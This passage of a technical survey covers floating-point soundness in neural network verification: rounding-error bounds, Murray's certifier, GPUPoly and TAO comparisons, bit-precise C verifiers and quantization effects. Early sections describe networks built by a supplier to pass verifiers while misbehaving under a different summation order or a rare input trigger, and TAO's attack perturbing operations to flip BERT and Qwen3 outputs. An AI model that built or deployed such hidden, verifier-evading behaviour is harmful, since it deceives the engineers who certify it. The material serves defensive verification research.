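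This can change the network's behaviour almost completely. In one comparison, the same weights gave 98.11% accuracy in one environment and 0.11% in another on the same test images. The first figure equals the accuracy of the MNIST classifier that Zombori and colleagues used, so this is presumably the same classifier with a detector added. If so, the second figure is far below the 10% that guessing among ten digits would give, which means the network was designed to give wrong answers in the second environment and isn't merely losing precision.

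Szász and colleagues then ran several well-known verifiers on networks of this kind, with one case based on precision and several on summation order. Every verifier they tested missed the precision case and the hardest of the order cases. These failures are a direct problem for tools such as GPUPoly, which claim to cover more than the real-number function, but they don't contradict certificates that are only about that function.

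Engineers should run the test set once on the deployed system for every supplied network, which would immediately reveal a classifier with 0.11% accuracy. But this test covers only the environment in which the engineer runs it, and that environment may change later. A supplier could also make the bad behaviour depend on both the environment and a rare input pattern, as in the network by Zombori and colleagues, and ordinary test images would then not reveal it in either environment.

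### Finding the worst order

To cover an environment that may add in any order, an interval verifier would need the lowest and highest results over all orders. Long sums have too many orders to try them all. Three terms allow three orders (not counting swaps within a single addition, which don't affect the result), ten terms allow about 34 million, and twenty allow about 8 × 10^21. Szász and colleagues conjecture that finding the extreme order is NP-hard. If so, no algorithm can do it efficiently in every case unless P = NP.

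Even if the conjecture is true, it rules out only the exact extremes. A verifier can still use a deviation bound that holds for every order, though it will certify fewer properties. The problem is much easier if the software uses only a few known orders. The verifier can then compute one interval per order for each neuron and pass the smallest range that contains them all to the next layer. This is sound for those orders and takes only a few times as much computation as a single pass, but it requires an accurate list of the orders, which vendors often don't document.

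Zombori and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in 2021. They conjectured that a supplier could exploit any fixed order of addition in the verifier, and argued that a verifier for parallel hardware must cover every grouping and ordering of each operation.

### Verifiers that account for order

The Szeged group behind the 2021 and 2025 attacks has since announced a remedy. In slides dated 11 February 2026, Szász describes an algorithm that accounts for how floating-point sums depend on the order of addition, and two verifiers that use it, FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic. The names suggest that the first propagates plain intervals and the second symbolic bounds. Szász claims that the approach is "uniquely capable" of bounding the numerical errors that the group's own networks exploit.

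The slides give no algorithm, proof or measurements, and describe the work as being prepared for publication. No paper on either tool appears to have come out since, so it is unclear whether the verifiers search for the extreme orders or use a looser bound, and how many certificates for ordinary networks they lose. Tsao and Talbot wrote in July 2026 that nobody had yet proposed a solution to the floating-point errors in existing verifiers. Their solver, JET, rounds outward, so it should catch the 2021 networks, whose certificates are false even over the reals. But it doesn't model the execution order or precision that the 2025 networks exploit.

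## Allowing for rounding in the network's execution

A verifier can extend a real-number proof to the running network by bounding how far the executed margin can differ from the real one. If the real margin is at least m everywhere in the region and the two margins never differ by more than E, then the executed margin is at least m − E. The certificate therefore holds for the execution whenever m exceeds E. Any verifier whose own arithmetic is sound can supply m, so the additional work is finding E.

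### How much error a sum can collect

A network mostly multiplies and adds, so a deviation bound starts from the error of a sum. In the standard error model, each addition returns the exact result times 1 + δ, where |δ| is at most u. Adding three terms from left to right gives

((x₁ + x₂)(1 + δ₁) + x₃)(1 + δ₂) = (x₁ + x₂)(1 + δ₁)(1 + δ₂) + x₃(1 + δ₂)

The computed sum is thus the exact sum of slightly altered terms. Summing n terms takes n − 1 additions, so each term is multiplied by at most n − 1 of these factors, whatever the order of the additions.

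The product of m such factors is at most (1 + u)^m. Because (1 + u)(1 − u) is less than 1, this is at most 1/(1 − u)^m, and (1 − u)^m is never less than 1 − mu. As long as mu is below 1, each term therefore changes by a relative amount of at most

γ(m) = mu/(1 − mu)

and the error of the whole sum is at most γ(n − 1) · (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|). For a weighted sum, each product rounds once more, so the factor becomes γ(n) and the absolute values are those of the products.

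In the running example, the absolute values of the terms add up to about 2^25, and γ(2) is about 2u. In float32, the error bound is therefore about 4, which ruled out a certificate earlier. In float64, it is 2 × 2^-53 × 2^25, or about 7.5 × 10^-9. This is far below the smallest real margin of 0.5, so the verifier accepts.

A verifier can use a tighter error bound when more is known about the order of the additions. If a routine adds 4,096 terms in pairs, then adds the resulting sums in pairs, and so on, each term passes through only 12 additions, so γ(12) replaces γ(4,095).

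### Where the bound gives out

The formula for γ(m) requires mu to be below 1. Float16 has u = 2^-11, so mu reaches 1 after 2,048 accumulated roundings. In bfloat16, it reaches 1 after 256. Using (1 + u)^m − 1 avoids the restriction, but for 4,096 roundings in float16 it is about 6.4, which permits an error of more than six times the sum of the absolute values.

A float16 sum of 4,096 terms can be badly wrong. If every term is one, adding from left to right gives 2,048, because float16 cannot represent 2,049 and the tie rounds back down to 2,048 every time.

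Accumulating in float32 solves most of the problem, because γ for 4,096 roundings is then about 2.4 × 10^-4. Many accelerators multiply float16 numbers and add the products in float32, which can hold each product exactly because the product has at most 22 significant bits. Rounding the sum back to float16 adds a relative error of at most 2^-11, or about 0.05%, but only once per neuron.

### From one sum to a whole network

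Murray derives a deviation bound for a complete network and adds it to the test by Tobler and colleagues, which requires every margin to exceed Lε. He keeps L for the real-number function and accounts for rounding separately, because the executed network has no useful limit on its rate of change. Even when two inputs are as close as the number format allows, rounding may move the output by a fixed amount.

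The calculation updates two upper bounds at each layer. r bounds the Euclidean length of the vector of real activations, and D bounds the distance between the executed activations and the real ones. Both bounds must hold for every input within ε of x, so r starts at ‖x‖ + ε, where ‖x‖ is the length of x. D starts at 0 because the network receives its input without rounding.

At each layer the certifier first rules out overflow, because the error model is valid only if no overflow occurs. The executed activations entering the layer have length at most r + D. Multiplying this by the length of the longest row of weights gives an upper bound on the size of every weighted sum. The certifier enlarges this bound to allow for rounding, adds the largest bias, and checks that the total is below the largest number in the format. It checks the largest possible single product in the same way, and issues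 no certificate if either check fails.

It then updates both numbers. For a ReLU layer with n inputs, weights W and biases b, and leaving out a tiny term for results near zero, the new values are

r′ = ‖W‖ r + ‖b‖

D′ = ‖W‖ D + κ ‖|W|‖ (r + D) + u ‖b‖

Here ‖W‖ is the operator norm, the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector, and κ = (1 + u)^(n+1) − 1 accounts for the n roundings in a weighted sum and one more for adding the bias. The first part of D′ is the old deviation, stretched by the layer, and the rest is new rounding error. The rounding term uses |W|, which is W with each entry replaced by its absolute value, because positive and negative products can cancel while their rounding errors remain.

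Suppose a float32 network has 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 128 neurons and no biases. In both hidden layers ‖W‖ is 1 and ‖|W|‖ is 5. The input has length 10, and ε is 0.3. In the first layer κ is about 4.7 × 10^-5, so D is 4.7 × 10^-5 × 5 × 10.3, or about 0.0024. The second layer adds only 0.0004 because it has fewer inputs, bringing D to about 0.0028.

### The final check

For the last layer, we need a limit on the error of the margin. The network computes the two competing scores separately, so their rounding errors may add up instead of cancelling. Comparing the scores adds no rounding error. In the example, suppose the weight rows of the two classes differ by a vector of length 1.4, and the sum of their entrywise absolute values has length 2. The error of the margin is then at most 1.4 × 0.0028, plus 0.0002 for the last layer's own rounding, or about 0.0041.

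Call this limit E_ball, because it holds throughout the ε-region, and let E_x be the corresponding limit at x alone, which is 0.0040 here. For any x′ in the region, the argument has three steps:

executed margin at x′ ≥ real margin at x′ − E_ball

real margin at x′ ≥ real margin at x − Lε

real margin at x ≥ executed margin at x − E_x

The certifier therefore accepts x if, for every competing class,

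executed margin at x > Lε + E_x + E_ball

Two error terms are necessary because the certifier uses one executed margin to draw a conclusion about another, while L relates only the corresponding real margins. A MILP verifier that bounds the real margin over the whole region would need only E_ball. In the example, L is 1.4, so the real-number test requires a margin above 0.42 and the new test requires one above 0.428. Passing the new test guarantees that every representable input in the region gives the same class, without overflow and without a tie.

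The same formulas show why the certifier rejects everything on the tampered MNIST network. A bias of 10^6 on each of 128 neurons gives activations of length 1.1 × 10^7. With the last layer of the example, E_x and E_ball would each exceed 170.

‖W‖ and ‖|W|‖ must never be underestimated, because r, D and L would then be too small. Murray computes both norms with his float64 version of Gram iteration. MᵀM and MMᵀ have the same norm, so he saves time by using the smaller matrix. For the first CIFAR-10 layer, this means 512 × 512 matrices instead of 3,072 × 3,072, which cuts the time from minutes to seconds.

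### Replacing worst cases with measurements

Worst-case bounds compound through the layers and can far exceed the actual deviation from the real-number result. Before deployment, an engineer can measure part of that deviation by running the network with the same weights in float64, which represents every float32 weight exactly and has a negligible deviation bound of its own.

At x itself, the certifier measures the distance between the float32 and float64 activations in the last hidden layer and adds the bound on the float64 error. By the triangle inequality, the float32 activations are at most this total distance from the real-number activations. The certifier uses this total in E_x instead of the worst-case D.

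E_ball covers inputs that nobody has run, so the certifier can't measure the deviation there. It can still use a smaller r, because real activations are usually much shorter than the product of the norms allows. Suppose the float64 run of the example gives first-layer activations of length 3. Moving the input by up to 0.3 changes that length by at most 0.3, because the layer's norm is 1. So r for the region is 3.3 instead of 10.3, and the second layer's new rounding error falls by about two-thirds.

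### What the proof covers

The bound on weighted sums holds for any order of addition, so on paper the certificate covers every order the machine might use. It should also hold for networks that detect a change in summation order and behave differently. The machine-checked proof, in the theorem prover Rocq, covers only left-to-right addition. It includes all of Murray's numbered theorems and assumes a short list of standard properties of matrix norms.

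Murray developed the Rocq proofs with AI tools and audited the definitions, assumptions and main statements himself. Rocq checks every proof step, regardless of who or what wrote it, so the remaining risk is that a statement doesn't mean what it should. The certifier is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python. Murray tested it against the verified program by Tobler and colleagues, and the certifier's real-number part gave identical results on their three networks.

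Several conditions limit where the certificate applies:

- The activation function must not round. ReLU, absolute value and hard tanh qualify, but sigmoid and ordinary tanh don't.
- The theory doesn't yet cover residual connections or separate batch normalisation, and the program handles only fully connected ReLU networks. Murray expects ordinary convolutions to fit the theory, though a Winograd convolution isn't a plain weighted sum.
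- Fused operators, hardware-specific routines and reduced-precision accelerators are future work.
- The machine must keep very small numbers instead of flushing them to zero. Murray found that TensorFlow flushes them in float32 and float64, with no supported way to stop it.

The original constants are unsound on a machine that flushes subnormal numbers to zero. An extension worked out on paper raises the absolute error allowed per operation in float32 from 2^-150 to 2^-126 and allows for it in additions too. The resulting certificate is valid whether or not the machine flushes, and the larger allowance makes a negligible difference in float32.

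### Certificates kept and lost

Murray ran the certifier on six float32 networks for MNIST, Fashion MNIST, CIFAR-10, HIGGS and EMNIST. HIGGS is a two-class particle-physics task with 28 input features. EMNIST is a set of handwritten characters with either 62 classes (ByClass) or 47 (Balanced). The table gives the percentage of test inputs that each version of the test certifies.

| Network | ε | Real-number test | With worst-case deviation bound | With float64 measurements |
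|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |
| HIGGS | 0.1 | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| EMNIST ByClass | 0.3 | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| EMNIST Balanced | 0.3 | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |

On MNIST, the certifier loses 24 of 9,574 certificates when it accounts for rounding in the network's execution. It also rejects all the counterexamples that Murray found at tiny radii, so the small loss doesn't mean that it ignores rounding.

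CIFAR-10 loses more than half of its certificates because its inputs are long relative to ε. The ratio of input length to ε averages 207 for CIFAR-10 and 35 for EMNIST ByClass, which loses few certificates. Network size doesn't explain the difference, since both networks have the same hidden layers. The ratio matters because rounding error grows with the input's length, while Lε grows with ε. Giving the small example above a typical CIFAR-10 input, of length 29.2, and ε = 0.141 raises the rounding allowance from 0.008 to 0.023 and lowers Lε from 0.42 to 0.20. In Murray's actual networks, the average allowance is 1.09 times the average Lε on CIFAR-10 and 0.08 times on EMNIST ByClass.

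Width also matters, but less. On HIGGS networks with five hidden layers, widening each layer from 128 to 1,024 neurons raised the loss from 0.42 to 5.93 percentage points. With measurements, the loss stayed at or below 1.4 points.

In float64, the certifier keeps every real-number certificate on all six networks. In float16, it certifies nothing, and it rejects the CIFAR-10 network outright because its 3,072 inputs give nu = 1.5.

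Calculating the norms takes between 5.5 seconds and a little over three minutes, and is done once per network. Certifying each input then takes 2 to 16 milliseconds on a laptop processor.

These results depend on how the networks were trained. Nobody had tampered with them, but all six come from globally robust training, which aims to make a network pass this kind of Lipschitz test. A network trained only for accuracy would probably have a much larger L and fail the real-number test on most inputs, even without any allowance for rounding.

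### Comparison with GPUPoly

GPUPoly is also claimed to cover floating-point execution. Murray compared the two tools on the five image networks by counting the inputs that were both classified correctly and certified. GPUPoly had an easier task because it limits the change to each pixel, and Murray chose that limit so that the region GPUPoly had to check fit inside his own.

GPUPoly's float32 analysis performs so badly that a comparison with it would mainly have measured rounding in the tool itself. Murray therefore also built a more generous version, which analyses the network in float64 but adds float32 rounding error for each product. This version doesn't add the full float32 error for the additions, so it isn't sound for float32 and gives GPUPoly an advantage. All figures in the table are percentages of the test set.

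| Network | Murray, real-number | Murray, float32 with measurements | GPUPoly, real-number | GPUPoly, generous float32 | GPUPoly, original float32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40 | 95.31 | 97.09 | 96.73 | 90.46 |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54 | 79.08 | 49.43 | 17.49 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 3.00 | 0.02 |
| EMNIST ByClass | 75.37 | 75.01 | 74.46 | 52.13 | 0.00 |
| EMNIST Balanced | 71.25 | 70.06 | 54.54 | 0.69 | 0.00 |

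On CIFAR-10, GPUPoly verifies more inputs than Murray's certifier over the real numbers but far fewer in float32. Murray's certifier accounts for rounding by subtracting a single quantity from the margin, and the norms limit how fast that quantity grows from layer to layer. GPUPoly instead widens its range at every product, and the widenings multiply through the width and depth of the network. The version of GPUPoly that allows for rounding was also slower, at 92 to 547 milliseconds per input on a data-centre GPU.

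The comparison is clearly biased, since Murray ran it himself on networks trained for his kind of test. That could explain the gap between the two real-number columns, but it explains less of GPUPoly's drop from its own real-number result, which comes from accounting for rounding. In float64, accounting for rounding doesn't lower GPUPoly's result either, so its float64 certificates remain useful for a network that runs in float64.

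FMIPVerify is one of the few other tools that offer this kind of guarantee. It builds rounding into a MILP, but according to Murray, its developers tested it on images shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels and on networks about a tenth the size of his.

### Altered weights instead of altered outputs

*Deterministic and probabilistic rounding error analysis of neural networks in floating-point arithmetic* (Beuzeville, Buttari and colleagues, 2025) uses backward error analysis to describe rounding as a change to the weights. It proves that the computed output is exactly what the real-number network would return if each weight were changed slightly. For a ReLU layer with n inputs, the relative change is at most γ(n), apart from any error in computing the ReLU itself. With 784 inputs in float32, each weight changes by less than 0.005%.

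The result has a simple form because it doesn't require tracking deviations through the layers. It also covers activation functions computed with rounding error, such as tanh. For large inputs tanh is almost flat, so only a large change to the input can reproduce a small rounding error in the output. Beuzeville and colleagues therefore suggest computing activation functions more precisely than the weighted sums.

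To find how far the output can move, an engineer has to multiply the change in the weights by the condition number, which measures how sensitive the output is to such changes. The result is only a first-order approximation. The analysis covers a single input and assumes that nothing overflows. It helps engineers choose a number format, but it is not enough to certify a region of inputs.

### Worst-case, probabilistic and observed error

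The bound γ(m) covers the case where all m rounding errors push in the same direction. If the errors instead behave like random ones, each with mean zero whatever the earlier errors were, most of them cancel. The factor mu then falls to about λ√m·u, and the resulting bound fails with a probability of at most 2e^(−λ²/2). *TAO* uses λ = 4, which makes this probability less than 0.07%. For 4,096 roundings, the new factor is 16 times smaller than mu, and in float16 the bound is about 0.13, whereas γ(m) doesn't exist. For fewer than 16 roundings, the new bound is larger than the worst-case bound, so it doesn't help with the running example.

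A network contains many sums, and the rounding error in any of them can exceed the bound. Beuzeville and colleagues add up the failure probabilities over all the weights. With a million weights and λ = 4, the total exceeds 1, so it guarantees nothing. Raising λ to about 6.5 reduces the total to 0.1%, and the bound for 4,096 roundings is still almost ten times smaller than the worst case.

Even so, a probabilistic bound can't replace E_ball in a proof. Ordinary rounding is deterministic, and a certificate has to hold even for an input on which the errors add up instead of cancelling. In the running example, left-to-right addition in float32 rounds 2^24 + x down for every x in the region. The assumptions do hold for stochastic rounding, which rounds to one of the two neighbouring numbers at random, but the guarantee then holds with some probability over the random choices for each input, not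 for all inputs at once.

The probabilistic analysis better explains why large networks work as well as they do. If the weights are also independent with mean zero, the relative error per layer stays at a small multiple of u, whatever the layer's width. Beuzeville and colleagues tested the bounds while training two Fashion MNIST networks, comparing float32 results with float64 ones on ten test images. The general probabilistic bound was tighter than the worst-case bound but still pessimistic, and the bound for mean-zero weights was much closer to the measured error. They computed the probabilistic bounds with λ = 1, for which the formula does not guarantee that the bounds hold with any positive probability, so the test shows only typical behaviour.

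*TAO* reports the gap for much larger networks, one operation at a time. Its observed errors are differences between the results from different GPUs, not differences from the exact result.

| Network | Typical observed error | Typical theoretical bound |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-large (text classifier) | up to 10^-6 | 10^-3 |
| Qwen3-8B (language model) | 10^-6 to 10^-5 | 10^-3 to 10^-2 |
| ResNet-152 (image classifier) | about 10^-5 | about 10^-5, with some much larger |

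The observed errors also stayed roughly level from the first operation to the last. *TAO* doesn't carry its bounds through the network, an approach it describes as impractical for deep models.

In one of the paper's experiments, an attacker changes the result of each operation by no more than that operation's error bound and tries to make the network choose another class or token. With worst-case bounds, the attack succeeded for 58.6% of inputs on BERT-large when the target was one of the classes closest to winning, 12.6% on Qwen3-8B and none on ResNet-152. A verifier that allows for the full worst-case error in every operation would have to refuse at least those inputs, even with ε = 0. With probabilistic bounds, the success rate fell to zero on BERT-large and 2.4% on Qwen3-8B. With limits set from the measured differences between GPUs, the attack never succeeded on any of the three networks.

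## Verifying the floating-point program bit by bit

A deviation bound has to allow for rounding errors that a particular program may never make. An engineer can avoid this by verifying the program's code with every operation rounded exactly as the processor rounds it. Software verifiers already do this for ordinary C programs. C code also fixes the order of the additions, which an ONNX file doesn't. The proof covers only that order of operations, and it assumes that the compiler neither reorders the sums nor fuses multiplications with additions.

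### From C code to a formula

Many software verifiers use bounded model checking. They unroll every loop, replace each function call with the function's body, and give each assignment a new variable, which turns the program into a list of equations. Neural networks suit this method because their loops run a fixed number of times. The verifier then adds the limits on the input and the negation of the property. For the running example, with the property that the margin m is positive, the result is

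0.5 ≤ x ≤ 1

s = 2^24 ⊕ x

m = s ⊖ 2^24

not (m > 0)

⊕ and ⊖ are float32 addition and subtraction, including rounding. An SMT solver looks for values that satisfy all four lines. It finds x = 0.75, s = 2^24 and m = 0, a counterexample that an engineer can replay on the real program. With exact addition and subtraction, the four lines have no solution.

### Addition as a circuit

Most solvers handle ⊕ exactly by replacing each number with its bits and each operation with a logic circuit, a technique called bit-blasting. *An Efficient Floating-Point Bit-Blasting API for Verifying C Programs* (2020) describes the version in ESBMC, a verifier for C. This version unpacks each number into sign, exponent and significand, restores the leading 1 that float32 doesn't store, performs the operation, rounds, and repacks the result.

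The earlier SoftSign example, x/(|x| + 1), shows what this precision can detect. Manino and colleagues wrote a short C program asserting that SoftSign never decreases, for all inputs except infinities and NaN ("not a number", the result of undefined operations such as 0/0). The assertion fails for the inputs 15 and 15 + 3 × 2^-20, and the trouble starts when the program adds 1 to the larger one:

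1. **Align.** The larger input is 15,728,643 units of 2^-20, and the number 1 is 8,388,608 units of 2^-23. The circuit shifts the second significand three places to the right, which gives 1,048,576 units of 2^-20.
2. **Add.** The sum is 16,777,219 units of 2^-20.
3. **Normalize.** This sum needs 25 bits, one too many. The circuit shifts it one place to the right and raises the exponent by one, leaving 8,388,609 units of 2^-19 and a dropped bit worth half a unit.
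4. **Round.** Half a unit is a tie, and 8,388,609 is odd, so the result rounds up to 8,388,610.

The denominator is now too large by 2^-20, which pushes the quotient below SoftSign(15). If a shift drops many bits, the circuit keeps only the first few of them and a "sticky" bit that is 1 if any of the others was 1, which is enough to recognise a tie.

The input bits are unknown in the solver, so each stage becomes a set of constraints instead of a calculation. Adding two bits and a carry, for example, takes 14 clauses, each requiring at least one of a few conditions to be true.

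### Why networks overwhelm the solver

Multiplying two 24-bit significands takes 576 one-bit products and about 550 one-bit additions, so encoding a straightforward circuit takes more than 9,000 clauses. A layer with 64 inputs and 64 neurons has 4,096 multiplications, or almost 40 million clauses, not counting the sums and rounding. When the weights are known, each zero bit in a weight removes a row of additions, but the formula remains very large.

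The search is an even bigger problem than the size. The last bit of one sum can decide how the next sum rounds, so the solver must track low-order bits that almost never affect the predicted class. Some facts about these circuits are still practical to prove. *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers* (2026) shows that the formula for a + b = b + a splits into small parts that follow the stages of the adder. The two circuits agree after each stage, so a proof can go one stage at a time. Two ways of computing a long sum have no such matching intermediate results. This may be why, in earlier work that Manino and colleagues cite, software verifiers could not prove two matrix multiplication algorithms equivalent for inputs larger than 10 × 10 × 10.

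### Intervals inside the same tools

Software verifiers can also compute a range for each variable, which takes much less computation. For instance, a range may show that a ReLU is always active, so the solver can ignore one of its two cases. Ranges alone are enough for the running example, because rounding both ends of each range to nearest gives exactly 2^24 for the sum and 0 for the margin.

Ranges are not enough to prove a property that depends on how variables are related. Suppose a program computes z = x − 0.5x for x in [1, 2]. Both operations are exact in float32, so z is half of x and never falls below 0.5. Interval arithmetic gives [0, 1.5] because it treats x and 0.5x as independent. Splitting the input range into a few pieces proves z ≥ 0.4, but proving z ≥ 0.5 requires a piece that contains only x = 1. A bit-precise solver can prove z ≥ 0.5 directly because it represents both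 terms using the same bits of x.

UAutomizer, another C verifier, first tries an analysis that isn't bit-precise. On neural network code, this analysis often stops at basic operations such as absolute value and maximum, and the tool has to start again in its bit-precise mode.

### A benchmark of network code

NeuroCodeBench 2.0, by Manino and colleagues, tests software verifiers on such code. It contains 912 C programs, 450 of them safe (the property holds) and 462 unsafe. They range from single mathematical functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. The last column of the table gives the average over eight verifiers, with wrong answers in brackets.

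| Category | Programs | How the correct answer was established | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single layers | 86 | By construction | 42% (4%) |
| Activation functions | 57 | Running every float32 input | 25% (16%) |
| Mathematical functions | 58 | Running every float32 input | 16% (14%) |
| Networks with a limited rate of change | 108 | By construction | 9.8% |
| Logical formulas written as ReLU networks | 96 | By construction | 7.6% (4.4%) |
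| Networks that approximate a polynomial | 96 | Running every float32 input in the training range | 6.6% |
| Hopfield networks, which restore a pattern of signs | 80 | By construction | 5.9% (3.8%) |
| Reinforcement learning controllers | 296 | VNN-COMP results | 3% |
| Probability density networks | 35 | VNN-COMP results | 0% |

Some of these answers are more certain than others. Those found by running every input are certain for that implementation. For the two categories from VNN-COMP, Manino and colleagues replayed the known counterexamples on the C code and dropped 2 of 208 unsafe programs because none of the counterexamples for those two still worked. The "safe" answers in these categories come from real-number verifiers, so rounding could make some of them wrong. The answers for the Hopfield networks rely on monotonicity, but SoftSign, one of the two activation functions in those networks,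 is not monotonic in float32. A threshold set exactly at the computed limit could therefore be wrong in the last digit.

Each verifier had 15 minutes of processor time and 15 GB of memory per program.

| Verifier | Correct "safe" | Correct "unsafe" | Wrong "safe" | Wrong "unsafe" | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 66 | 305 | 0 | 121 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 76 | 86 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 44 | 71 | 0 | 82 | 715 |
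| PeSCo | 24 | 25 | 10 | 0 | 853 |
| CPAChecker | 18 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 9 | 27 | 0 | 12 | 864 |
| 2LS | 12 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 903 |

On average, the tools answered 11% of the programs correctly and 3% wrongly, and gave no verdict on the remaining 86%. Nearly all the errors were false alarms. These waste an engineer's time, but the engineer can detect them by replaying the counterexample, at least with CBMC and ESBMC, which supply complete counterexamples. PeSCo's ten wrong "safe" verdicts, almost a third of all its "safe" verdicts, are more serious because they certify unsafe programs as safe. Almost all wrong answers of either kind came within the first few seconds.

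The 2024 competition version of ESBMC made no mistakes in this test. The benchmark's developers also work on ESBMC, but they ran that version without changes. Other versions did worse. The 2022 version declared 234 unsafe programs safe, more than half of the total, because of a bug in one of its proof methods. Nobody noticed the bug until the first version of the benchmark appeared. The 2025 version solved 231 programs but wrongly declared ten safe, and the 2026 version solved only 114, with no errors. A bit-precise method therefore doesn't guarantee a sound tool, and an engineer who relies on such a tool should first run the exact version on programs with known answers.

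### Where the tools stop

ESBMC solved 72 of the 86 single-layer programs, whose layers have between 2 and 10 inputs. It solved far fewer whole networks:

- Of the 108 programs whose networks have a limited rate of change, it solved 16. Every proof of safety was for a network with layers of width 4, which has fewer than 80 parameters. For wider networks it only found counterexamples.
- Of the 96 logical formulas, it solved all 12 with five variables and four with eight. The networks for five variables have between about 120 and 320 parameters.
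- Of the 96 polynomial programs, it solved the six simplest.

None of the eight tools solved any of the probability density programs, and only CBMC solved any of the reinforcement learning programs, completing 80 of 296. These networks have two or three hidden layers of 32 to 256 neurons, which is tiny compared with the networks that real-number verifiers handle.

### Functions without a specified rounding

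The IEEE 754 floating-point standard requires correct rounding for addition, multiplication, division and square root, but it only recommends providing functions such as exp and tanh. The C99 language standard leaves the accuracy of the basic operations and the mathematical library to the implementation. A proof about code that calls tanh therefore depends on which library the device uses.

CBMC usually assumes such a function can return any number, sometimes within a sensible range. This is a safe assumption for a proof, but it produces false alarms, because the solver can choose a value that no real library would return. 2LS does not analyse programs that call these functions. ESBMC substitutes code from MUSL, an open-source C library.

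Manino and colleagues added MUSL's source code to every program so that the verifiers could analyse the functions themselves. CBMC's wrong answers fell from 121 to 25 and Pinaka's from 82 to 5. But the extra code made the programs harder to analyse. ESBMC solved 147 programs instead of 162 and gave three wrong answers, and PeSCo's wrong answers rose from 10 to 45. A second library, CORE-MATH, rounds its results correctly, but it often computes in float64 to do so, which makes the formulas larger. With either library, the proof applies to the device only if the device runs the same library that was verified.

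### Rounding inside a MILP

MILP could in principle model rounding exactly. Between 2^24 and 2^25, for example, float32 numbers are 2 apart, so the constraints would require the rounded sum to equal 2k for some integer k and to lie within 1 of the exact sum, with an additional rule for ties. But the spacing changes at every power of two, so the model also needs binary variables to select the right range. Every operation would need these variables, whereas the real-number encoding needs only one binary variable for each ReLU whose input range crosses zero. Fixed-point numbers have the same spacing everywhere, which makes exact encoding more practical. *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, by Mistry, Saha and Biswas, provides such an encoding for quantized networks.

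For floating point, *Sound Floating-Point Neural Network Verification with MILP* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses an over-approximation instead. Its tool, FMIPVerify, replaces each floating-point result with a real-number interval that contains it, then solves an exact MILP for the resulting network. In the running example, rounding changes 2^24 + x by at most 1, so such an encoding allows any margin between x − 1 and x + 1, which can be as low as −0.5. The tool would correctly fail to certify a positive margin, but it also could not prove that the margin is never negative. A bit-precise verifier can prove this because the program always returns 0.

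Yang and colleagues report a significant improvement over MIPVerify on small floating-point networks. The improvement is presumably fewer false certificates, since allowing for rounding can't make more properties true. The intervals cover only the network's rounding, so the method still needs one of the earlier safeguards against the MILP solver's own tolerances.

### When to use a bit-precise verifier

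For an activation function with one float32 input, exhaustive testing is better than any of these verifiers. There are about 4.3 billion float32 values, so a program that checks 100 million per second needs 43 seconds. Even monotonicity can be checked by comparing each output with the output for the next input. Bit-precise verification becomes useful when a function has several inputs or runs in float64, because exhaustive testing would then take too long.

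Bit-by-bit verification can also rule out overflow and NaN, which don't exist in real arithmetic. SoftMax, which turns scores into probabilities, divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. In float32, the exponential of 89 overflows to infinity, and dividing infinity by infinity gives NaN. To rule this out, a verifier only has to show that the scores stay below about 88 and that the sum of the exponentials doesn't overflow, which interval reasoning can often do even for larger networks. The engineer has to write the assertion carefully, because every ordering comparison with NaN is false. If the program reports an error when the margin m ≤ 0, it will miss a margin of NaN, which it would catch if it reported an error unless m > 0.

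I would attempt a bit-precise proof of a whole network only for controllers with at most a few hundred parameters. Larger networks need a real-number proof with a deviation bound. Bit-precise tools can still look for bugs in these networks and check small pieces of code on which the bound depends, such as an activation function that rounds.

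## Finding out whether a proof survives quantization

Engineers often verify a network first and quantize it afterwards to fit it on a small device. Quantization rounds every weight to the nearest multiple of some step, but the proof covers only the original weights.

A neuron computes 0.3x₁ − 0.2x₂, and the network is right whenever the result is positive. If both inputs are between 0.8 and 1, the output is at least 0.3 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.04, so a verifier correctly certifies the property. Rounding the weights to multiples of 1/4 changes them to 0.25 and −0.25, and the neuron then computes 0.25(x₁ − x₂). At x₁ = x₂ = 1 the output falls from 0.1 to 0, and it is negative whenever x₂ is larger than x₁, so the property no longer holds.

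A smaller step doesn't always help:

| Step | Weights | Lowest output in the region |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.5 and 0 | 0.4 |
| 1/4 or 1/8 | 0.25 and −0.25 | −0.05 |
| 1/16 or 1/32 | 0.3125 and −0.1875 | 0.0625 |
| 1/64 | 0.296875 and −0.203125 | 0.034 |

The property holds at the coarsest step, fails at the next two, and then holds again. The result depends on which way each weight happens to round. Both roundings lower the output at a step of 1/4 and raise it at 1/16.

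### Robustness lost and regained

*How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner, 2020) shows that adding bits can make a network lose robustness even when its weights are stored exactly. The paper's smallest example has one input, four hidden neurons and two outputs. Its weights need only one fractional bit, so the only errors come from truncating intermediate results. For perturbations of up to 1 around the input 3/2, the network is robust with one or three fractional bits but not with two. For perturbations of up to 2 around 9/2, only the two-bit version is robust.

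Their main experiment used an MNIST classifier with 784 inputs, hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, and ten outputs. They trained it in floating point and then quantized it to 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 bits. They checked each quantized version's robustness by translating its integer arithmetic exactly into a formula over bits and giving it to the SMT solver Boolector. They used Reluplex to check the original network over the real numbers. They tried 300 test images, allowing each pixel to change by one brightness level in the first 200 and by two in the rest. On 56 images, at least one check ran out of time. The table gives image counts for the other 244, calculated from their percentages.

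| Bits | Robust before and after | Robust only before quantization | Robust only after quantization | Robust in neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 162 | 61 | 8 | 13 |
| 7 | 207 | 16 | 4 | 17 |
| 8 | 216 | 7 | 1 | 20 |
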